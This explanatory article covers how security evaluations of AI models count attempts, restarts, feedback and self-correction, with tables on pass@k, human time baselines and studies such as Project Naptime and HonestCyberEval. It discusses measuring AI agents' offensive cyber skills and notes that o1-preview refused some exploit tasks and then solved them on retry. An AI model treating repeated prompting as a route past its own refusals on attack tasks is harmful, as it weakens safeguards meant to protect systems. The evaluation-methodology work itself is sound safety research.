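# Repeated Attempts and Self-Correction in Security Evaluations of AI Models

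## What counts as an attempt in a security evaluation

A security evaluation of an AI model measures how well the model can attack or defend computers, through tasks such as finding flaws in software, working out what a program does without seeing its source code, and moving through a network. AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations to judge what a new model would let people do. The evaluator gives the model a task on an isolated computer, lets it work, and checks whether it succeeded. But a model rarely behaves the same way twice, and it can often fix a mistake once it has evidence of one. The score therefore depends partly on how many tries the evaluator gives the model, what information it provides after a failure, and how much computation it allows.

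In an invented case, a model receives a small compiled program that accepts a serial number only if the number matches the username typed beside it. The model has to work out the rule and write a script that produces a valid serial for any username. A separate program, the checker, tests the script on usernames the model has never seen and returns only "correct" or "incorrect". The evaluator runs the model from scratch five times and allows up to three scripts per run. In two of the runs, the checker rejects the first two scripts and accepts the third. In the other three runs, it rejects all three scripts.

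The evaluator could publish any of these numbers without lying:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the first script in each run counts | 0% (0 of 5 runs) |
| Any script in a run counts | 40% (2 of 5 runs) |
| Every script counts separately | 13% (2 of 15 scripts) |
| Chance that at least one of two runs succeeds | 70% |
| Chance that at least one of three runs succeeds | 90% |
| The task counts as solved if any of the five runs succeeds | 100% |
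| The task counts as solved if most of the five runs succeed | 0% |

The 70% comes from the fact that seven of the ten possible pairs of runs include a success. A limit on tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, can also change the results. If both successes came only after the model had read and written a million tokens, a limit of 800,000 would turn every row into 0%.

Even the first row is hard to interpret, because it comes from rescoring old logs by first submission. A model that knew it had only one submission might have tested its script on more usernames before submitting it, and might have scored above 0%.

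### The kinds of task

Security evaluations most often use capture-the-flag tasks. In these puzzles, many of them from hacking competitions, the solver breaks or decodes something to recover a hidden string called the flag. Answers are easy to check. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used a version of Cybench, a set of 39 such challenges. The scoring software just checks whether the text the model submits contains the flag.

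Reverse engineering means recovering a program's structure and behaviour from its compiled form, without the source code. Capture-the-flag challenges have become the standard proxy for it, according to *Reveree* (2026), and evaluators almost always reduce an agent's performance on them to a single solve rate. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced a larger, more realistic test, built to match the scale and anti-analysis protections of real software. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the graded instances and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. The invented serial-number task is small by comparison, and close to the exercises in *CrackMeBench*, which David and Gervais (2026) assembled from purpose-built educational programs.

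In a vulnerability reproduction task, the model must produce an input that triggers a flaw somebody has already found and documented. CyberGym, a benchmark that David and Gervais contrast with their own, uses this kind of task and gives the model source code.

Exploit development starts at that point. *ExploitGym* (2026) can give the agent an input that triggers the bug, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and the agent has to turn the bug into a working attack. Going from triggering a bug to fully exploiting it can be a long process, so *ExploitBench* (2026) divides it into 16 separately measurable steps.

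A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must complete a chain of attack steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates an attack on a corporate network and has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of ranges that combine breaking into web applications with moving through the internal network behind them. Ranges usually give partial credit, so the result of a try is an amount of progress and seldom a plain yes or no.

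### The agent's loop

In these evaluations, a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools (usually a command line), memory and instructions. In each turn, the model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The turns repeat until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

Most scaffolds need a way for the model to declare that it has an answer. In Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models), the model calls a submit tool, according to the institute's *ReAct Agent* page. A submission is whatever the model hands over this way. The checker, a program or a person, decides whether the submission succeeds. A run is everything from a fresh start, with no memory of earlier tries, to the end of the loop. It may contain hundreds of turns and several submissions, or none.

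*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop runs until the model solves the task or has taken *N* turns. The outer loop clears the model's memory and restarts the inner loop, up to *k* times.

Evaluators use different limits to stop a run that is making no progress. One is a token budget, which caps the text the model may read and write in a run. McFadyen and colleagues count everything towards it, including the model's private reasoning, and the capture-the-flag results they use had a budget of 50 million tokens per run. David and Gervais limit a run to five minutes, and *CTFusion* (2026) limits spending to three dollars. The version of the InterCode benchmark in the UK AI Security Institute's *InterCode* documentation stops by default after 50 messages.

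Any limit creates failures that have little to do with ability. When a run reaches its message limit, Inspect scores whatever output exists, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Errors and Limits* page notes that the result will presumably be "incorrect". In David and Gervais's records, agents sometimes found the part of the program that validated the password, kept exploring instead of submitting, and ran out of time on a task they could probably have solved.

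### Four ways of trying again

A model can retry within a single run without submitting anything to the checker: it writes a script, runs it, reads the error and fixes the script. David and Gervais state explicitly that such local tests and exploratory commands are not submissions. Evaluators control this kind of retrying through the number of turns, the token budget or a time limit. When Wei and colleagues raised the maximum number of turns from 10 to 30, their agents solved more tasks, though each increase helped less than the one before. They also warn that an agent sometimes gets stuck repeating the same command, which extra turns do little to fix.

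How much a model can find out on its own depends on the task. In a reverse-engineering exercise, the model has the program and can try a password on it before submitting. This may explain an odd-looking result from David and Gervais, who allowed three submissions per run. For each of the three models, on every group of tasks, the success rate was the same after three submissions as after one. It seems that the models mostly either got the answer right the first time or submitted too late to try again. With five minutes per run and at most twelve tasks in a group, this is weak evidence about resubmission in general.

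When a model can resubmit after a rejected answer, the rejection gives it information it can use in the next submission. Evaluators call this correctness feedback. Inspect allows one submission by default, but if the evaluator raises the limit, a model that submits a wrong answer can continue the same run with its memory intact. The InterCode documentation lists a default limit of three wrong submissions. McFadyen and colleagues capped submissions at 999 per run.

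McFadyen and colleagues also ran a version in which the model got only a neutral acknowledgement that the scaffold had saved its answer. In this version, any resubmission is the model revising its answer without being told it was wrong, and the evaluator has to decide which answer to score. They gave credit if any submission was right. When they rescored by the first or the last submission instead, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, software engineering and expert knowledge. Their security data came only from runs with correctness feedback. Crediting any right answer is generous without such feedback, since a real user would have to work out which answer to believe.

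A model can also restart with notes from a failed run. Wei and colleagues call their version of this "iterative prompt refinement." After a failed run, the model reads the record of what went wrong and its own earlier revisions, then rewrites the instructions for the next run. That run begins with an empty memory and a clean target, but with better instructions. It falls between a resubmission and a fresh start. Statistics that assume independent tries fit such runs poorly, because the third run depends on what went wrong in the first two.

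When restarting from nothing, the evaluator wipes the memory, restores the target and runs the same model on the same task again. The model carries over no lessons, so the evaluator relies on the randomness in its output to produce a different approach. This only works if someone can restore or copy the target. Wei and colleagues found that the number of restarts in earlier evaluations ranged from 3 in the original Cybench paper to 30 in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 12 in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini.

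In the invented example, the five runs are restarts from nothing, and the second and third scripts within each run are resubmissions with correctness feedback. If the model tested its script on a username of its own before submitting it, it was using tool output. Nobody passed notes from one run to the next. Doing so might well have led to more than two successes, but the resulting count would not fit any row of the table.

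### pass@k, and the trouble with "attempt"

Nearly all of this literature uses two measures. The first, pass@1, is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The second, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, averaged the same way. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark aimed at defence, gives every agent four runs of up to an hour on each task and reports 67.1% pass@1 and 79.2% pass@4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The twelve-point difference comes from allowing the same model four runs instead of one. The benchmark's four best models are within three points of one another on pass@1, so comparing one model's pass@4 with another's pass@1 would tell a reader almost nothing about the models.

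The labels do not always mean this. David and Gervais use pass@1 for "the first submission in the run was right" and pass@3 for "one of the three submissions in the run was right". For the same five logs of the invented task, their definitions give a pass@1 of 0% and a pass@3 of 40%, while the definitions based on runs give 40% and 90%.

Evaluation software can cause the same confusion. Inspect averages repeated runs by default, but it can also take the best or majority result, compute pass@k, or check whether all *k* runs succeed; the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page lists these options and several more. The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB), a set of capture-the-flag tasks, instead counts a task as solved if any of ten runs succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* page warns that if users change the number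 of runs without also specifying the scoring rule, they will get an average instead. For the invented task, this mistake would change the score from 100% to 40%.

The word "attempt" is even more confusing because it can mean either a run or a submission within a run. In Inspect's agent settings, it means a submission within a run. In *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the same institute, "10 attempts per task-model combination" means ten runs. *CWE-bench* also uses the word for runs. *Beyond Success Rate* allows three "submission attempts" in each of three independent "epochs", so a model gets up to nine chances at a flag. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the record of a joint testing exercise by several national AI safety institutes, uses both "attempts" and "samples" for what appear to be the same ten runs.

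People who write evaluation code confuse turns with attempts too. Until a correction on 1 May 2026, the Inspect version of 3CB passed each challenge's limit on turns to the setting called "attempts". As a result, the number meant to limit the agent's actions in a run instead set how many answers it could submit.

Keeping the counts separate lets an evaluator ask whether an allowance is fair, meaning whether a person doing this work for real would get that many tries and that much information after each. Inspect's documentation says that allowing several submissions is often a good model of the work, since an engineer fixing a bug can rerun the tests repeatedly. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses, an example from Wei and colleagues, allows far fewer tries. The evaluator should also consider how much the allowance changes the score, because a lenient rule that adds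 one point needs far less justification than one that adds thirty. A published result should give readers enough information to judge both the fairness of the allowance and its effect on the score, but many publications currently do not. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources on the benchmarks they studied, most of them outside security, and found that 46% did not give the number of submissions per run, 56% the number of runs per task, and 69% the token budget.

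## Whether repeated attempts are a fair stand-in for human security work

Security professionals fail many times before getting a result, and nobody counts those failures as separate attempts. Whether allowing a model ten runs or three submissions is too generous depends partly on how much trial and error a person does in one job.

### What one human attempt contains

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to re-create a recent job on screen and explain their decisions. Eleven of them hunted for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. They mostly worked in the same way. An engineer starts with an overview, usually by listing the text and system functions that appear in the program. The engineer then scans the promising parts, guesses what they do and tests the guess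 with a small experiment. The result leads to more scanning and another guess, until the engineer finds what they were looking for. Thirteen of the 16 tested guesses by running the program under chosen conditions, and 12 used a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the user can inspect its memory.

Many of these guesses are wrong. One participant suspected that a program could read a piece of memory before anything had been written to it. He traced the four routes through the relevant function. Two wrote to the memory, and the other two returned an error that made the program exit, so the suspected flaw did not exist. In an evaluation, this would show up as a few turns of a run, with no submission.

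The participants said their original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks. The interviews averaged 70 minutes, and people re-creating finished work forget some of their dead ends, so the real jobs probably contained more failures than the researchers saw. Small exercises can also take hours. In *RE-mind* (2022), 72 novices and experts spent 16,325 minutes on two unfamiliar programs, or nearly four hours per person.

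Exploit development involves a similar loop. A crash shows the developer that an input has reached the flaw, the debugger shows the program's state at that point, and the developer changes the input and runs the program again. Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, call vulnerability research "inherently iterative".

An evaluator who accepts only one answer and gives the model no way to test it asks for something security professionals rarely do. A one-submission rule is much less strict if the model can run the program as often as it likes before submitting. It is still stricter than real security work when the checker tests something the model can't, because a person whose exploit fails would normally fix it.

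### Project Naptime

Some evaluations in 2024 tested models under harsh conditions. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests published that year, a model received the source code of a small program and had to supply an input that would crash the program or make it print a score it should never print. The model had to reply with only the answer, without using tools or writing out its reasoning. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence.

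Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard. They built a scaffold called Project Naptime, based on how human researchers work, and proposed five principles for this kind of evaluation:

- The model should have room to reason at length, since longer explanations had led to more accurate answers.
- It should be able to interact with the program, so that it can correct near misses.
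- It should have specialised tools, such as a debugger and a Python interpreter for exact calculations.
- Software should verify each answer with certainty, for instance by checking whether the program crashed.
- The model should explore different hypotheses in several independent runs.

They had hoped that a model could consider several hypotheses within one run, but found this "highly inefficient". They don't report an experiment that isolates the effect. *Failing to Explore* (2026) offers some support. It gave models a fixed number of queries on search puzzles unrelated to security. Splitting the queries among separate threads improved the results for every model on every puzzle, even though a single thread could have made the same queries. Apparently the models settled on one area too early, and starting afresh forced them to look elsewhere.

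Glazunov and Brand compared Naptime with the original one-answer format, with one try and with twenty. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The memory corruption scores come from a corrected version of the test, because many of the original programs had an unintended shortcut that made them easy to crash.

| Test and model | One answer, no tools | 20 answers, no tools | One run with tools | 20 runs with tools |
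|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
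| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The largest reported improvement was 20-fold, from the 0.05 that Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows to 1.00. Most of this came from the tools and the room to reason, since a single run already scored 0.71. On memory corruption, a single run with tools was little better than an answer without them for GPT-4 Turbo, and slightly worse for two of the other models. Twenty runs with tools helped much more. Repeating the answer without tools helped less, and on both tests those scores either levelled off or looked likely to. On buffer overflows, all the successes without tools earned only partial credit, so Glazunov and Brand expected the scores to level off at around 0.50 however many answers the models gave. Restarts seem to help more when the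 model can test something in each run.

Another headline figure, 0.76 on memory corruption, dates from before the correction. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55 once the shortcut was gone.

Twenty runs can also use twenty times the computation of one, so the table doesn't show that restarts are the best use of a fixed amount of computation. One result in the write-up suggests that longer runs may be better. On the uncorrected memory corruption test, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 runs of up to 16 steps each. Doubling the number of runs raised the score to 0.68, while doubling the maximum steps per run instead raised it to 0.76, apparently on the same test. This is one model on one flawed test, so I consider it weak evidence.

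but it fits what came later. On five benchmarks outside security, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less than older ones when an evaluator splits a fixed budget among restarts. Naptime's preference for many short runs is best read as advice about the models of 2024. Its case for tools, interaction and reliable checking has aged much better.

### Whether a restarted model resembles a person trying again

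Unlike a person, a restarted model doesn't remember what failed in earlier attempts. *Mastermind* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. On 200 vulnerability reproduction tasks, it compared independent restarts with a series of attempts in which each one received feedback from those before it. With GPT-5.5, restarts solved 63.0% of the tasks and attempts with feedback solved 77.0%. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 42.5% and 53.0%. After only two rounds, GPT-5.5 had already solved 38.5% with restarts and 50.0% with feedback.

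Independent restarts differ from human persistence because the model can't use what it learned in earlier attempts. This makes restarts the harder test, so a model that can carry its lessons forward will usually do better than it did with independent restarts.

Human memory isn't a perfect standard either. The experienced engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) struggled to track their hypotheses and organise their results. One of Votipka and colleagues' participants described going down a "long rabbit hole" because he had missed something basic at the start. Forgetting can even help, as in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), where a chain of fresh sessions made faster early progress than one resumed session on all three software-building tasks.

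A related complaint is that ten runs resemble ten people more than one person trying ten times. This seems correct, so an evaluator who sees a model solve a task in one run out of ten can't claim that it matches a competent professional, whom an employer would expect to succeed most of the time. But ten runs are less varied than ten people because they share the same training and blind spots. *Mastermind* attributes the flattening of its restart scores to runs that increasingly revisit similar hypotheses.

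For an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve, the price of the runs matters more than how many people they resemble. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Anyone who can afford one such run can probably afford ten, but they might not be able to afford ten exploit developers.

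Repeated attempts also require someone or something to recognise the one that worked, and people often have nobody to tell them. How much this matters depends on the task. Wei and colleagues argue that success is obvious in much of offensive security, because the attacker gains access or reads something secret. A crash is similarly hard to miss. Reverse engineers sometimes build their own check. One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study thought he had recognised a known encryption algorithm, so he ran a public version of it and the malware on the same file to see whether the outputs matched.

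In other security work, the tester's answer is a judgement that might be wrong. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine real vulnerabilities and did better than nine of the ten people, but only 82% of its submissions were valid, so two were false. If the evaluator had privately told it which findings were real, it could have dropped the false ones and looked more reliable than it was. McFadyen and colleagues sensibly argue that correctness feedback is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

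### Targets that cannot be reset

The strongest objection to repeated runs is that attackers can't reset every target. Wei and colleagues separate targets that an attacker can restore or duplicate from those that keep a record of what the attacker has done. If a test crashes a program on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can restart it and lose nothing. They can't do that with a website that blocks their address after a suspicious request. In the procedure Wei and colleagues describe, an attacker gets exactly one run against a target that can't be reset.

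The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Wei and colleagues also use password guessing by the QakBot malware as an example of something an attacker can repeat freely, even though the guesses go to network services. Whether an attacker can keep guessing freely depends on how the owner has set up the service, not just on the type of task.

Allowing only one run may also be too strict when the target is a whole network. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that intruders in 2025 spent a median of fourteen days inside a network before they were detected. That leaves time to recover from mistakes. The figure covers only intruders who got in and were eventually detected, so it is little help in estimating how often a clumsy first move ends an operation. Still, an attacker on a live network often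 has room for several errors, but cannot return the network to its original state.

The usual reply to the objection is that attackers can rehearse. If the target runs a commercial or open-source product, an attacker can install the same product and fail against it in private. Wei and colleagues describe attackers gathering information about a target, building a copy that behaves like it, and improving their agent on the copy before making one real attempt. This reply works well for flaws in widely available software, but less well for custom code, unusual settings, or defenders who react, because attackers can't copy what they don't know about.

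An evaluator could simulate rehearsal by letting a model practise on a copy of the target with unlimited resets, then scoring a single run on a slightly different target. This would account for practice, which a single run alone ignores, without assuming, as twenty runs do, that failures on the live target have no consequences.

The table applies these arguments to four kinds of work.

| Task | Testing within a run | Correctness feedback | Fresh restarts |
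|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering a local binary | As much as the budget allows | Realistic if the program itself accepts or rejects an answer; unrealistic if the answer is a description of what the program does | Many |
| Exploit against a local copy | As much as the budget allows | Realistic, because the developer can see whether the exploit worked | Many |
| Remote service | Limited, since requests can trigger blocks or alarms | Only what the service itself reveals | Usually one on the live service; many on a copy, if the attacker can get one |
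| Full intrusion | Free on the attacker's own machines, limited on the victim's | Partial: gaining access is obvious, but finding the right data may not be | One per network, with room to recover from some mistakes |

Cyber ranges stand in for the work in the last row of the table, but evaluators still reset them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The institute's ranges imitate small networks with no active defenders, and the agent starts with access to the network. Six in ten is therefore an estimate of the chance of success against one such network. Reporting that the model succeeds with ten tries would be misleading, unless the question is about an attacker who has ten similar networks to choose from.

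### How evaluators put a time on human work

Comparing models with people requires data on how people perform the same tasks. Many security evaluations express the comparison as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. These human times are often based on weaker evidence than the model scores.

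The most direct way to measure how long a task takes a human is to pay experts and time them. AISI did this for over a third of its suite of short security tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. These tasks matter most for the newest models and are also the most expensive to time.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used estimated human times for four of its five sets of tasks, and most of those estimates were produced with AI assistance. A follow-up plan, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), proposed paying a security expert for better estimates and giving each model three to five runs per task instead of one.

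Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, later brought in ten professionals for a larger study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with two million tokens, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about three hours. *Think Fast* (2026) reused one set of short command-line tasks from the Lyptus study, but had real timings for only 36 of its 127 tasks. Where several people had done the same task, it used the geometric mean of their times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For times of 10 and 40 minutes, the geometric mean is 20 minutes, while the ordinary average is 25.

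The only measured times in Peters's original study were "first bloods" from hacking competitions, the time the first team took to solve each challenge. These are easy to collect because the competition has already recorded them. But a first blood is the fastest result from a large field, often by a team whose members worked in parallel. If the fastest team took 30 minutes on a challenge that takes a typical expert three hours, a model that solves it gets credit for a 30-minute task. In the discussion under *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* on the forum LessWrong, Peters agreed that this may help explain why the study's horizons were so much shorter than those for software engineering.

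One objection to repeated attempts is that ten runs of a model are more like ten people than one, but human baselines can create the reverse mismatch. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from the top 1% of teams at a competition where 8,129 teams had registered. Comparing a single model run with those times would set one attempt against the best of thousands of teams.

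First-blood times leave out failures, since a team that never solves a challenge has no solving time. Evaluators who time their own experts have to decide how to count those who give up. AISI describes its baselines as the time experts took to complete the tasks, which doesn't specify how it treated unfinished attempts. Dropping those attempts makes a hard task look shorter than it is, because only the fastest or luckiest people remain. If someone stops after eight hours, the evaluator knows only that this person needed more than eight.

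Failures can be common in human security work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025, including technical users with some security background, found the harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult. Averaging completion times over only the successful attempts would put any such task at under eight hours, even if most of the group never finished it.

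The comparison also depends on who the people are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, notes that its experts knew less about each task's background than an ordinary employee would, which may have made the tasks look longer. They were also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which may have had the opposite effect.

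### Matching on time or cost

Counting attempts is a poor way to compare people with models because attempts have no standard length. A person's attempt may last ten minutes or two weeks. A model's attempt ends at a limit the evaluator sets, and doubling that limit changes how much work one attempt can include.

Total time or cost at least measures the amount of work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time the task takes a skilled person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. This relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only on security and software engineering tasks, but there is no comparable relationship between a person's number of tries and a model's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, sets budgets of up to eight hours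 of wall-clock time.

Comparing models with human experts can give different results for time and cost. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* examines Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones, which took around ten hours, cost about $80, and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those steps corresponded to about six hours of expert work. The model was slower than a person, but the person would have cost $600 at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour. Both comparisons are unreliable because they use only the model's best run and leave out the cost of the others, which completed as few as 11 steps. They also rely on an estimate of 14 human hours for the whole range, which AISI now puts at roughly 20.

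The invented serial-number task from the previous section, in which two of the model's five runs succeeded, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose each run took 12 minutes and cost $2, and three experts try the same task at $100 an hour. One solves it in 60 minutes, another in 120, and the last gives up after 180.

| Measure | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tries that succeed | 67% (2 of 3) | 40% (2 of 5) |
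| Time of a successful try (geometric mean) | 85 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total time per success, failures included | 180 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total cost per success, failures included | $300 | $5 |

The experts needed fewer tries, but the model was six times faster in total time per success and 60 times cheaper. Comparing the experts' 85 minutes with the model's 30 would count the model's failures but not the experts', making the experts look more than twice as fast as they were.

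These figures assume that both the model and the experts could test their answers freely, which is reasonable for a program on one's own computer. If the serial number had to go to a remote service that locked after one wrong answer, the model's spare time would not help, because its first script failed in all five runs. The experts' records would also need rescoring to count only their first answers, though such rescoring is only a rough guide for either side.

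## Deciding what feedback and self-correction to allow within a run

Once an evaluator knows whose work a task represents, they next decide what feedback to give the model when it makes a mistake. The table lists the usual options, from least to most permissive.

| Allowance | What the score measures | Where a person would get the same information |
|---|---|---|
| One submission | Getting it right first time | A live system that locks or raises an alarm after one mistake |
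| Resubmission without feedback | Noticing one's own mistakes | An analyst rereading a report before sending it |
| Tool output, such as a crash report | Debugging | Exploit development on a local copy of the target |
| Correctness feedback | Searching until something works | A competition scoreboard, or a program that accepts or rejects a serial number |
| Partial credit shown to the model | Closing in on a known goal | Rarely available; the nearest thing is a tool that shows which parts of a program an input reached |

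The order of the rows is approximate. A crash report that names the faulty line can be more useful than the word "incorrect", and evaluators often combine rows, for example by giving the model tools but accepting only one submission. Evaluators can also award partial credit without showing it to the model, which changes the score but doesn't make the task easier.

### HonestCyberEval's loop

Ristea and Mavroudis (2024), in *HonestCyberEval*, built an evaluation around tool output. They used a version of the web server Nginx into which the organisers of AIxCC, a competition for automated security tools, had planted 14 flaws. For each flaw, the model receives the source files that contain it, the name of the error it should cause, and the code of a harness, a small test program that passes input to the server. The evaluators patch the other 13 flaws first. The model then works through a loop:

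1. It writes an input.
2. The harness passes the input to the server, while a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal uses of memory, checks for errors.
3. If the sanitizer reports the expected error, the task counts as solved and everything stops.
4. If not, the model receives the output and writes a criticism of its own input.
5. It writes a new input, with the earlier inputs and the criticism still in memory.

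Each run allows at most five inputs because further tries had not helped in early tests. If all five fail, the model starts again from scratch, up to a limit of three runs, or 15 inputs in total.

The results are now dated. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 13 of the 14 tasks for $105.54, o3-mini solved 10 for $8.47, and GPT-4.5-preview solved only 7 for $327.46.

o3-mini's score of 10 out of 14, or 71%, is closer to a pass@3 than a pass@1, with up to five submissions in each run. If 71% was exactly its average chance of solving a task within three runs, its single-run score could be between 34% and 71%. It would be 71% if the model always solved ten tasks and never solved the other four, and 34% if all 14 were equally hard, since 1 − (1 − 0.34)³ is about 0.71. The same reasoning puts o1-preview's single-run score between 59% and 93%. Counting only the first submission in each run would lower these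 scores further, unless the later submissions never solved a task. Stopping at the first success also makes the single-run rate harder to estimate.

Some of the retries made up for refusals rather than a lack of skill. o1-preview sometimes replied that it couldn't help with the request, and later solved tasks it had refused. Under a one-submission rule, those refusals would have counted as inability.

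The design can't show how much the self-criticism contributed, because every retry included both a criticism and new sanitizer output. Research on self-correction suggests the new output matters more.

### Self-correction without outside evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to review them without new information. Some earlier studies had reported gains, partly because the researchers used the correct answers to guide the process. If a loop stops as soon as the answer is correct, it never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so the score cannot fall.

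A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a model first gets a share *a* of the tasks right. On review, it repairs a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*,

which is an improvement only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*. A model that starts at 50% gains whenever it repairs more often than it spoils. One that starts at 90% has to repair at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils. Correctness feedback removes the problem by setting *b* to zero.

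Later work has found more benefit from self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports average gains both with and without outside resources, but more consistent ones with them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues asked five models to answer, then review and revise without tools or hints. The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic problem where the model looks for values that make a formula true, which are hard to find but easy to check. The review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of the answers.

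Results were more mixed on other tasks. On multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%. In a word game with no single right answer, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns and did worse. Models gained more on the kinds of reasoning puzzle whose answers were easier to verify, as judged by other language models (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may gain less because they already check their work before answering.

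*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested corrected an error more readily when it came from outside than when the same kind of error appeared in their own output. Ordinary words such as "but" and "however" could prompt a correction, which suggests that the models had the ability but weren't using it. The study points to training data as one reason models miss their own mistakes, since typical examples in several widely used sets contain no corrections.

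### Why executable checks help, and where they stop helping

In many security tasks, as in the logic problem, an answer is much easier to check than to find. The model can also check its answer in these tasks by running something, so it doesn't have to rely on its own judgment.

Two studies of attack scaffolds removed this kind of evidence. In *Co-RedTeam* (2026), success on Cybench fell from 59.1% to 17.5% without execution feedback. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system that reproduces publicly documented flaws. Without its feedback loops, it reproduced 5 of 15, a fall of 67%, which implies that the full system reproduced all 15. Both falls probably overstate how much feedback helps models in general, because the developers designed these systems around feedback, and without it they may work worse than a simpler system that never had it.

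Tool output is much less helpful when it doesn't show what went wrong. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) examined 340 runs in which a model submitted at least one input meant to trigger a known flaw. The first input worked in 48.5% of them. When it failed, the second worked 14.8% of the time, and from the third onwards the success rate settled near 3% per try. At that rate, a run would need another 23 tries to have a 50% chance of success.

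In one run, the model submitted 243 different inputs without success, 226 of them after its reasoning had begun to repeat word for word. Every input had the same wrong first byte. The feedback showed that the program hadn't crashed but not that the file was malformed, and the model never inspected the file. According to the study, nearly all the runs included the right hypothesis about the flaw within a few messages. The good runs were those in which the model built its input accurately and debugged it when the feedback was vague.

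*POMA* (2026) found similar stagnation in exploit development. It compared 447 revisions with the versions before them, counting a revision as progress only if there was evidence from the target. Only 7.6% advanced the exploit, while 85.0% made no difference and 7.2% made it worse. In a much smaller set of 12 runs, models verified all their actions in the successful runs, 60% in runs that stalled and 52% in runs that went backwards. Verification may have caused the success, or a model that is doing well may have more to verify.

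A correction can also remove what makes an exploit work. *PentestEval* (2025) gives models up to five rounds to repair exploits that contain syntax errors, using the output from running them. In its tests of exploit writing, models seem to have mistaken characters needed to trigger a flaw for typing errors and removed them.

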